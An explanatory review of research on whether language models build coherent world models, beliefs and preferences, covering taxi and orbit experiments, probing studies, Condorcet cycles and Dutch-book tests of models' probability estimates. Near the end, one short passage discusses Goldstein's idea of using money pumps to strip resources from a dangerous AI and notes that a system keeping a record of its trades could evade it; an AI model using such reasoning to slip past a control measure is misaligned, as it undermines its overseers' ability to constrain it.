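### How good predictions and a bad map coexist

Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example of a predictor that contains no information about its world. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

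The shortest-route model had a less obvious shortcut. A taxi on a shortest route never doubles back or wanders off, so the model could do well by learning which turns belong to a trip between two given places, without learning what lies down the streets that such trips avoid. A single random turn takes the taxi somewhere no training ride with that start and destination would have gone. A model with a map could continue from there, but one that has learned only trips has no basis for choosing the next turn. Millions of trips would surely take less space to store as a single map, so training didn't achieve a saving that was available.

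The design of transformers may contribute to the inconsistency. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that attention lets a network look up any earlier turn, so predicting the next token doesn't require a compact summary of where the taxi is. They repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. With 75% of turns replaced, 85% of routes were valid, up from 74%, and the score for matching continuations was 65%. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, the figures rose to 95% and 71%. This suggests that some of the inconsistency came from ending training early, and some from training only to predict tokens.

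### A map inside the random-walk model

Reconstructing a map from a model's routes can't show whether the model has a bad map or uses a good one badly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, therefore examined the activations of the random-walk model from the original study. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from these activations with at least 90% accuracy. The activations also encoded the streets. Given an intersection and a turn, a probe identified the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

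The model also uses this map. In 200 test cases, the researchers edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. The model's next turn was correct for the new position 93% of the time. When they used random intersections in the edit instead, the figure was 8%.

The errors arise because the model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, where they overlap. The signal for the current position usually dominates, but when it weakens, signals for other intersections interfere, and the model may make a turn that would be legal somewhere else. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions. Even if the model's loss were one bit higher at all of them, its average loss would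 rise by only a thousandth of a bit, so training puts little pressure on the model to correct the problem. But the random pairs used to draw the map were much further apart than the starts and destinations in training, and such positions were 54 times as common in rides between them.

Beckmann and colleagues also found that the model reached its destination on 81% of these rides and made an illegal turn on only 8.5%, so at least half of the failed rides included no illegal turn. They explain the failures on matching continuations similarly. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed, the activations gave the correct shared intersection after both routes. The model lost track of the taxi's location later, on the difficult continuations.

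Their explanation is persuasive but incomplete. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout each ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. But in a test that usually replaced the model's choice with its least likely legal turn, success rose only from 63% to 72%. The score for matching continuations rose from 52% to 69%. Either the edit was too crude or something besides losing track of its position also limits the model.

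The defence doesn't apply to the other two models. The measure that identified 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model identified only 13% in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained with simulated traffic. All three training sets came from one city and contained no false directions, so accurate data about the same city was not enough to produce a map. The rides also had to combine the streets in many ways, including routes a driver would have no reason to take. People write mostly about what they expect readers to care about, so ordinary text may cover some subjects as broadly as the random walks covered the streets, and others as narrowly as the shortest routes did.

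### Orbits and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ask whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of planets' positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

To see what the model had learned, the researchers developed an inductive-bias probe, which examines how a model generalises from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends on its state, which consists of its mass, the sun's mass, and its position and velocity relative to the sun. The researchers invented a quantity that depends only on this state and trained a copy of the model on 100 examples of it. They then recorded the copy's predictions for moments in other orbits, and repeated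 the procedure with 100 sets of examples. If the model organises orbits by their Newtonian state, moments with similar states should get similar predictions each time, and moments with different states should usually get different ones.

The model did poorly compared with a simple program that received the state directly. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

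The researchers also trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They then ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of predictions. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

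The first doesn't contain the distance. When the same search used predictions from a program with access to the true state, it found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a search that has to return a formula will return a strange one if the predictions are noisy. Finding five formulas therefore doesn't prove that the model has five laws. But the result does show that the model learned to forecast positions almost perfectly without learning much that helped it predict force.

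### Ellipses instead of forces

One can predict a planet's path without knowing the forces on it. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who has seen enough of an ellipse can continue it. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that transformers can learn orbits either by continuing the ellipse or by computing forces, depending on how researchers set up the task.

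They first found a fault in how the original design represented position. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network treats neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones, so it has to learn which are close together. It had learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of position from its token embeddings had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Such a poor representation of distance makes the network unlikely to discover a law that depends on it.

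Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on exact coordinates, with some noise added to the inputs. A network given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network given only the last two positions encoded the force better (R² of 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

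An ellipse describes these orbits consistently and accurately, so a network can fail a test for Newton's laws and still have a coherent model of how planets move. However, that model will be the one that makes the best forecasts in training, and it may not help with other questions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that fits ellipses will fail in situations unlike its training data. They used simpler data than the original study, with a single interval between observations.

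In Othello, too, the models seem to learn mainly what they need to make predictions. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still gave a board with the correct set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model represents intersections similarly if they allow the same turns. They regard this as useful, because if the model mistakes one such intersection for another, it will usually still make a legal turn.

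### What the two sides conclude about language models

Vafa and colleagues conclude that a language model can perform a task well without a coherent picture of the situation. In their 2024 study, they gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. They then gave the models pairs of descriptions that allowed the same seating arrangements and asked, for each description, whether various further statements could be true. GPT-4's answers for the two descriptions fully agreed in only 21% of cases, and the best of the eight models reached 53%.

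The 2025 study ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the path of a planet and ten values of the force, with no indication that they were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. All three models had presumably read Newton's law many times, so they probably didn't recognise where to apply it. Newer models may do better on both tests.

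Beckmann and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that mistakes in a model's output can't determine what it represents. They recommend studying separately how a model represents its surroundings, keeps track of its position and chooses what to do. They leave open how far their findings apply to worlds more complicated than a street grid.

The most direct evidence from large language models comes from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which extends the work of Shai and colleagues. The researchers gave six open-weight models long strings made up of only two or three different letters, generated by 40 hidden processes. They invented 30 of the processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. For every process, a linear map from the activations recovered the ideal observer's probabilities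 for the hidden states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Editing the activations to match other probabilities shifted the models' predictions accordingly.

The output did not make full use of this information. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model typically predicted about as accurately as a program that looks only at the last four or so letters. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on more natural text that had a hidden variable built into it. That model's activations contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's probabilities.

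These results favour Beckmann and colleagues' view that a model can represent more than its output reveals. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes with little randomness, and each model had to follow only one of them within a single prompt. A model could do that and still hold beliefs about rivers or capitals that conflict from one prompt to the next. Researchers have to compare a model's answers to related questions to find such conflicts, for example by checking whether the probabilities it states are consistent with each other.

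## What a perfect predictor of disagreeing authors would say and choose

A network that predicts text perfectly gives every continuation exactly the probability it has in the training text. It could still give conflicting answers to related questions if the people who wrote that text disagreed with one another. Two arguments show how, one for beliefs and the other mainly for preferences. Comparing them is a good test of whether prediction treats beliefs and goals differently, because a perfect predictor's conflicts can't come from limited capacity or limited training.

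### Two authors with different styles

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a short theorem about beliefs. The theorem assumes that two authors write equal amounts of the training text, and that one always asserts a certain claim while the other always denies it. Each author writes in their own usual style a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the time and in the other's style the rest of the time, where r, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly style correlates with author.

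Suppose the claim is that the river holds fewer trout than ten years ago, and r is 0.6. The author who asserts the decline writes formally 80% of the time, and the author who denies it, 20%. By Bayes's rule, a formal passage is 80% likely to come from the author who asserts the decline. A perfect predictor therefore gives the claim a credence of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a chatty one. For any r, the two credences are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2.

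If the network trades at these prices, it is certain to lose money. A trader can sell it a £1 ticket on the claim for 80p in formal English and buy an identical ticket back for 20p in chatty English. Whatever has happened to the trout, the tickets cancel and the trader keeps 60p. In general, the sure profit is r for each ticket sold and bought back, or r/2 per unit of total stake across both tickets.

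The network's probabilities can't be exploited within either style. After a formal question, for example, it gives the claim 0.8 and its denial 0.2, which add up to 1. Dragonevskiy traces the inconsistency between styles to log loss, which never compares the probabilities that one claim gets in two contexts. A larger network or more text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the theorem already applies to the best possible predictor.

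One objection is that the network is right to take style into account, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that this changes when people use the model, because they choose the language and format of their questions freely. A chatty question is no evidence that trout are plentiful. If a company tells its users that two forms of a question mean the same thing, a trader can profit from the difference between the model's answers, even if that difference has a reasonable origin. A network trained on text like this can simulate the text faithfully or give answers that don't depend on the wording, but not both.

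The reply is convincing if the company offers the model as an adviser. But it doesn't show that the network has conflicting beliefs about trout. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are correct forecasts of what two different writers would write. Adding a complete survey of the river to the training text wouldn't change these figures as long as the author who denies the decline kept denying it.

The theorem applies to values as well as facts, so the claim could just as well be that the council ought to build the bypass. The trader's profit depends on how many people disagree. If only 2% of authors deny the claim, and style is correlated with opinion as before, the network assigns the claim a probability of about 0.995 after a formal question and 0.925 after a chatty one, and that profit falls from 60p to 7p.

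### Four rankings and a cycle

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that next-word predictors can't have coherent preferences. Suppose someone asks a model to choose between each pair of the actions A, B and C, in a new conversation each time. The model's probabilities come from four possible rankings, each of them consistent.

| Ranking, best first | Weight | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
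|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

A model that always gives the most likely answer chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it will pay a little for each swap, it is vulnerable to the same money pump as the man in the restaurant.

This is a Condorcet cycle, named after Nicolas de Condorcet, who described it in 1785 as a flaw in majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the simplest case. A third of the voters rank x above y above z, a third rank y above z above x, and a third rank z above x above y. Two-thirds of the voters then prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x. In Goldstein's example, each ranking corresponds to a group of voters, and its weight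 is that group's share of the vote.

Goldstein goes too far in writing that a cycle is guaranteed once the model spreads its probability over enough rankings. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the model's choices follow it in every comparison. Even a large number of rankings may produce no cycle. Suppose everyone has an ideal tax rate and likes other rates less the further they are above or below it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences among the rates are then consistent.

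If three authors each rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cycles become more common with more voters and more options, but even small systematic departures from randomness can make them much rarer. Goldstein accepts elsewhere in the paper that the frequency depends on how much the rankings agree.

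Chatbots usually draw an answer at random, in proportion to its probability, rather than always giving the most likely one. Goldstein considers this worse, because two rankings are then enough to produce a cycle. If half the weight is on A, B, C and half on the reverse order, three separate answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time. But drawing at random can also prevent a cycle. With the four rankings in the table, it produces one only 28% of the time, whereas picking the most likely answer always does.

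### Averaging opinions and picking one

Goldstein has a similar example about probabilities. One claim is that an angler will win a seat on the council, and the other is that a commuter will win the same seat, so they can't both be true. The model spreads its probability over three coherent opinions about how likely each result is.

| Opinion | Weight | Angler | Commuter | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
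| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Someone unsure which of these opinions was correct would take the weighted average. Her answers would be coherent, since her chances for the angler and the commuter, 21% and 25%, add up to the 46% chance she gives that one of them wins. A model that outputs the most likely number each time gives the angler 30% and the commuter 40%, which add up to 70%, but gives only a 30% chance that one of them wins.

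If the model bets on those numbers, it pays $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the angler wins and $40 for a similar ticket on the commuter. It then sells, for $30, a ticket worth $100 if either of them wins. Whenever it collects $100 on one of the first two tickets, it owes $100 on the third, so it loses $40 whoever wins.

A perfect predictor can't avoid this by writing "21%", because that is the average of the three opinions, and nobody who holds any of them would write it.

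When the model picks the likeliest answer to each question, its stated probabilities are inconsistent, just as its preferences are. Its beliefs seem coherent and its preferences cyclic only if we average people's probabilities but pick the likeliest answer for their preferences.

The same thing happens with yes/no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a panel of three climate experts. One believes that carbon dioxide will pass a certain level, that passing it would cause a certain amount of warming, and therefore that the warming will happen. Another accepts only that the warming would follow if the level were passed. The third accepts only that carbon dioxide will pass the level. So a majority believes that the level will be passed, and a majority believes that warming would follow, but a majority denies that the warming will happen. A perfect predictor of these experts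 that always picked the most likely answer would give the same inconsistent set of answers. The encyclopedia shows that Condorcet's cycle has the same structure, with propositions such as "x is preferable to y".

Averaging probabilities has a mathematical justification. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List (2017) study how to combine people's opinions under two kinds of condition. Independence requires that the group's view on a question depend only on the members' views on that question. Consensus preservation requires the group to agree with its members when they all agree. With probabilities, these conditions lead to a weighted average, and Dietrich and List prove that the weights must be the same for every event. With yes/no judgments or rankings, similar conditions lead to a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one member's view. The difference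 therefore depends on whether opinions come in degrees, and yes/no beliefs about facts have the same problem as rankings.

A language model does average over authors in the probability it gives to "yes" before it answers. Kang and colleagues' mixture formula is a weighted average of this kind. If every author has firm and consistent opinions, and the wording of the question gives no hint of who is answering, the probabilities of "yes" form a coherent set of credences. Hofweber and colleagues' proposed method for reading credences from token probabilities would then find coherent beliefs in a perfect predictor.

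The model's credences can be inconsistent when authors are unsure. Under all three opinions in the table, the angler and the commuter are each unlikely to win. If people answer with their best guess, everyone says "no" when asked about each candidate separately, but the 40% who hold the first opinion say "yes" when asked whether either will win. The model then has credence 0 in each candidate winning, but 0.4 in one or the other winning.

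A coherent average may also be a poor guide to the truth. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that this kind of averaging can be justified on procedural grounds but not epistemic ones, meaning that it may combine opinions fairly without combining evidence well. A perfect predictor weights an opinion by how often people who hold it write such text, not by how much they know.

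### Utilities have no common scale

Averaging can make preferences coherent too, if we have utilities instead of rankings. Suppose each of Goldstein's four rankings belongs to a camp that gives its favourite action a utility of 10, its second choice 5 and its last choice 0. The weighted average for A is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 5. B and C also average 5, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie, which is coherent.

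But the tie depends entirely on the choice of numbers. If we double the utilities of the camp that ranks A first, the averages become 9 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. If we instead double those of the camp that ranks them C, B, A, the averages become 5 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so C comes out best. Doubling a camp's utilities changes none of its own choices, even between gambles, because the unit of utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is arbitrary.

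Adding up different people's utilities therefore requires a common unit. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a set of plausible conditions, including that the result always be a consistent ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Amartya Sen extended this result to utilities that measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another but have no common unit between people.

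Predicting text never requires a common unit for different people's utilities. To predict the choice between A and B, a network has to estimate how many people would choose each, and that number is the same whether one camp's utilities run from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 20. Credences don't raise this problem, because they run from 0 to 1 for everyone, and 1 always means certainty.

This difference between beliefs and goals is real, but narrower than in the original argument. A perfect predictor's probabilities for "yes" can be coherent credences without further calculation, but its probabilities for choices are coherent only as forecasts of what people will choose. To get a single ranking from them, someone would have to decide how much each camp's wishes count, and log loss doesn't reward any particular decision.

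### Mixtures in real models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for mixtures of this kind in seven open-weight models. They asked each model to compare every pair of items in four sets of 50. Two sets concerned facts (the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes), and two concerned values or taste (which person a runaway car should hit and which joke is funnier).

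The answers contained cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. In nearly all cases, the pattern of violations was too strong to be explained by a single ranking with random noise. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices on new pairs better than one ranking did, especially for half-lives and the runaway car.

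The mixtures appeared in questions of fact as well as questions of value. By the paper's estimates, models had more than one ranking in 11 of 14 cases involving jokes or the runaway car, and in 8 of 14 involving facts.

DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, put Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues attribute the mixtures of rankings on factual questions to persistent confusion about particular items, and the mixtures on questions about values to real differences in outlook. They acknowledge that correlated errors could look like a mixture and that no independent evidence confirms the rankings. Training that followed the prediction stage may also have shaped the results.

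Goldstein argues that no amount of scale will remove the incoherence. Yet *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models on one set of choices. More capable models may also differ in their later training, so this trend doesn't show what training on prediction alone would do.

### What Goldstein assumes

Goldstein's argument needs two assumptions about the model's probabilities. One is semantic coherence, which means that the probability of an answer depends on the question's meaning and not its wording. The probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" must equal that of "no" to "Is A not true?" Goldstein regards this as part of ideal rationality. He cites the reversal curse as an example of failure, in which a model trained to know that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can't answer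 "Who was the first woman in space?" GPT-4 made this kind of mistake less often than GPT-3.

Dragonevskiy's theorem shows that a perfect predictor may lack semantic coherence, since it can assign the same claim a probability of 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in another. The two arguments therefore cover different cases. If the wording hints at the author, the probabilities conflict. If it doesn't, the probabilities may be coherent, but choosing the most likely answers can still produce a conflict between them.

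The other assumption is that the model remains uncertain. In both of Goldstein's examples, no single ranking or opinion has more than half the weight. He considers whether a model could avoid this uncertainty by computing the average in an earlier layer and then writing "21%" with certainty. He replies that certainty would make the predictions worse, because people write about probabilities in as many different ways as they write about anything else. This is right when people disagree, but when nearly all of them agree, as they do that Paris is in France, near certainty gives a lower log loss.

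A model could also make its answers consistent by giving up semantic coherence. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for each of two incompatible claims and 0.8 for the claim that one of them is true. Picking the most likely answer to each question gives "no", "no" and "yes", which is inconsistent. The model could force the last answer to "no", but it would then predict badly, because most people would say "yes".

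Goldstein thinks chat training makes no difference, because a chat model still produces text from token probabilities. But chat training can concentrate those probabilities, as it did in Marks and colleagues' coin example, so the "never" in Goldstein's title is hard to justify for chat models.

### Within one conversation

Both arguments depend on asking each question in a separate conversation. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing, so they are evidence about the author.

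Only one of the two authors would answer "yes" to the formal question about trout. Once a perfect predictor has given that answer, it will therefore also say "yes" to a chatty question later in the same conversation, so the trader no longer makes a profit.

The cycle disappears too. If the model first picks A over B, that answer rules out two of the four rankings and leaves the ranking A, B, C twice as likely as C, A, B. The model then picks B over C, which leaves only the ranking A, B, C, so it picks A over C. But if the first question is whether to choose C or A, the model picks C, which rules out the ranking A, B, C. Two of the three remaining rankings put B above A, so it then picks B over A. Changing only the order of the questions moves A from first place to last.

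Committees can also make inconsistent decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a committee can guarantee consistency by letting earlier decisions bind later ones, but the result may then depend on who sets the agenda.

Goldstein accepts that a powerful model could be coherent within a conversation, and distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. He compares the agent of the context to a "resolute" chooser, who sticks to earlier choices even when they later prefer something else. This coherence requires that the authors themselves be consistent and that the conversation keep to one author's voice. It applies to both beliefs and preferences, so it doesn't support the idea that prediction unifies only beliefs.

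The same point limits Goldstein's proposal to use money pumps as a safety measure, to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. He notes that this might fail in long conversations and suggests that short ones could be safer. A system that kept a record of its trades could avoid the pump in the same way.

### Outputs and internal states

Dragonevskiy's theorem and Goldstein's examples are about what a model outputs. Goldstein also concludes that incoherent outputs don't prove there is no coherent mind behind them. He imagines a person trapped in a language model who can act only by setting its token probabilities. Her friends would see incoherent bets, although she might arrange for their first letters to spell "help".

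Goldstein nevertheless denies that the internal representations researchers have found are beliefs. A person's beliefs cause actions by combining with desires, whereas a model's representations cause outputs by making some words more probable than others. He concedes that this isn't decisive, since a network could in principle contain credences and utilities that control its token probabilities, but says the outputs would still lack the coherence we expect of rational action.

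This dispute is partly about what to call a belief. A network can combine its internal representations of facts with the goals of someone in the text. To predict whether an angler will support a bypass, for example, it has to combine what the road would do to the river with what anglers want. Beckmann and colleagues' taxi model did something like this when it chose turns that suited both its position and its destination.

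Neither argument shows whether the facts inside a network are consistent, because a network that stored one count of the trout and two opinions about it could give exactly the same answers as one that stored two incompatible counts.

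## Betting against language models' probability estimates

A model that perfectly predicts text by authors who disagree can lose money to a trader who asks it the same question in two different wordings. Real models predict imperfectly, so a trader might win either more or less from them than from a perfect predictor. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that language models' probability judgments often break the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. Researchers have since worked out how much a trader could win from such errors.

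### The largest guaranteed profit

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of stock market events. Each question gave a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days, divided by their standard deviation so that a typical day's movement is about 1. The model estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in some range. The cut-offs −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

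The researchers then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability the model gives to event *i*, and *b*ᵢ the trader's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j*, and 0 otherwise. The measure is

max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

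The limit on total stakes is necessary because a trader with a sure profit could otherwise multiply it for ever.

In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave a return between −1 and 0 a probability of 0.4000, a return between 0 and 1 a probability of 0.3833, and a return between −1 and 1 a probability of 0.8167. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add to 0.7833. A trader can profit from this by splitting a £1 stake equally among three bets priced at the model's probabilities. She buys a ticket on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range, where each ticket pays 33.3p if the return falls in its range. She spends 26.1p and receives 27.2p. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so she keeps 1.1p, a profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

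The same number measures how far the answers are from coherence. Raising the probabilities of the narrow ranges by 0.011 each and lowering that of the wide range by 0.011 makes the three answers coherent, and no smaller adjustment would. In general, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest distance *d* such that some coherent forecast is within *d* of every answer.

A forecaster can be coherent but badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Because the test checks coherence, not accuracy, we can run it without knowing what the market did next.

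### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

The study covered 100 combinations of stock and date and used 365,100 queries. The most coherent model was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Its mean guaranteed profit was 0.002, so on average its answers were within 0.2 percentage points of a coherent forecast. The profit reached 0.01 for only 6 of the 100 combinations. Rounding can explain at most 0.00005 of the profit. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had a mean profit of 0.199, so some of its answers were typically about 20 percentage points from any coherent forecast.

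The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their mean Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. This contrast probably has as much to do with the stock market as with the models, because next-day returns are so hard to predict that accuracy had little room to vary. Someone who always assumed a standard bell curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205.

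The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this relationship is mathematical, because Predd and colleagues' theorem implies that an incoherent forecaster could get a lower penalty, whatever happens, by switching to a coherent forecast. For Mistral Small, moving to the nearest coherent forecast would have lowered the total Brier penalty over the 14 events by at least 0.199², or 0.04. That is about 0.003 per event, a noticeable part of the gap between the best and worst models.

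### Linked events and irrelevant notes

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes forecasts less coherent. It did worse when questions linked two stocks or two days, such as the chance that both stocks would fall. This was partly because more events give a trader more bets to choose from. But among sets of equal size, those with closer logical links still raised the trader's profit by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. These are large increases, since the usual profit against this model was 0.002.

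Small changes to the prompt also affected the model's coherence. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count them itself made it much less so. Adding a recent headline about the company made it less coherent too.

Some notes that should have made no difference raised the profit up to tenfold. One was "my gut says the probability is around 70%". It accompanied every question, so a model that moved each answer towards 70% would give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Even the note "I had coffee this morning, by the way" significantly increased incoherence.

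When the model received all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. Random variation can't account for the difference, since 95% of its answers were identical across five repetitions when it received the questions separately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that beliefs elicited in different conversations often broke the rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation.

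So GPT-OSS-120B can give consistent probabilities when it sees the questions together, but it doesn't seem to use one fixed forecast when it answers them separately. This is only weak evidence against the argument that text from a shared world unifies beliefs. The training data doesn't include what a stock will do tomorrow, so the model has to estimate the probability anew each time. The argument is stronger for facts that many authors have written down.

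### One fact in two formats

Dragonevskiy tested four small chat models on facts of that kind, such as capitals and the lengths of rivers, and on claims about invented things. Dragonevskiy asked each question in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format, and read credences from token probabilities, much as Hofweber and colleagues do.

Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to end the project if the median guaranteed profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. The larger profits in the last three rows of the table come from a breakdown made afterwards, so they are more exploratory.

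| Guaranteed profit per unit staked | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main types of bet, within a format (median) | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| A claim and its negation, Russian (median) | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| A claim and its negation, English (median) | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| One claim in both formats (mean) | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

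The profit from betting on a claim and its negation can't exceed 0.5, which a trader gets if the model is certain that both are true or that both are false. The profit against the smallest model was close to this limit in Russian. Betting on the same claim in two formats was also profitable, and the 7-billion-parameter model did worse on this test than the 3-billion-parameter one.

The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals. Its conflicts were mostly about which of two mountains is higher and which of two rivers is longer. The median profit from negations and rewordings was 0.43 for mountains and 0.48 for rivers. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model's answers are unstable on facts it is uncertain about.

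The conflict between formats resembles the one that the two-author theorem predicts for a perfect predictor, though Dragonevskiy points out that the resemblance doesn't test the theorem. The resemblance also seems loose, because the theorem requires authors who disagree, and Russian and English writers presumably agree about which river is longer. A simpler explanation is that the model hasn't learned the answer and gives whichever reply the format makes more likely.

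The measurements are fragile. In an early run, one of the Russian answer options shared its first token with the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the run. Answers in a third format barely correlated with those in the other two.

### Models that are certain of everything

A model can pass many tests of coherence by being certain. If it gives probability 1 to a claim and to every rewording of it, no trader can profit from differences in wording. Dragonevskiy checked for this and found that the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gave nearly all their answers with extreme confidence. Traders' low profits against these models within a format are therefore poor evidence that larger models have better-organised beliefs. SmolLM3 behaved more sensibly and was more confident about real things than invented ones.

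Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) describe the same problem in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They argue that researchers rely too much on calibration, which requires, for example, that answers given with 70% confidence be right 70% of the time. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

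Matta and colleagues measured the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways. When they asked the model directly, it gave almost every answer a confidence near 1. Its confidences in the different answers to one question should have added up to 1, but were off by 5 on average. The stated confidences still looked consistent on two-step questions, because multiplying numbers near 1 gives another number near 1.

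They also measured the model's confidence by sampling 16 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. The model was less confident on 31% of the two-step questions after they told it the answer to the first step. They treat this as a breach of the rules of probability, since only the easier part of the question remained.

That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose someone asks where a film's director was born, and the model wrongly believes that the director is a famous Londoner. It will confidently answer "London". If it then learns that the director was someone obscure, it may have no idea where they were born. Both levels of confidence are consistent with a single probability distribution, because the director's name was new information. Some of the 31% may therefore come from the model learning something it didn't expect, and some may be noise from drawing only 16 answers.

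### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy next trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to avoid losing bets. One group of models was trained only to answer factual questions correctly. Another had the same training plus a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible trader, who could bet on negations and on differences between the two formats. On new claims, the trader's median profit from bets on negations was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. The mean profit from differences between formats was 0.043 with the penalty and 0.094 without it.

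But two of the four runs with the penalty collapsed, and those models did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, every credence was 0.5. In the other, the credences were extreme and consistent with one another but no longer related to the truth. A trader who looks only for contradictions can't profit from either, because credences can be consistent without being accurate.

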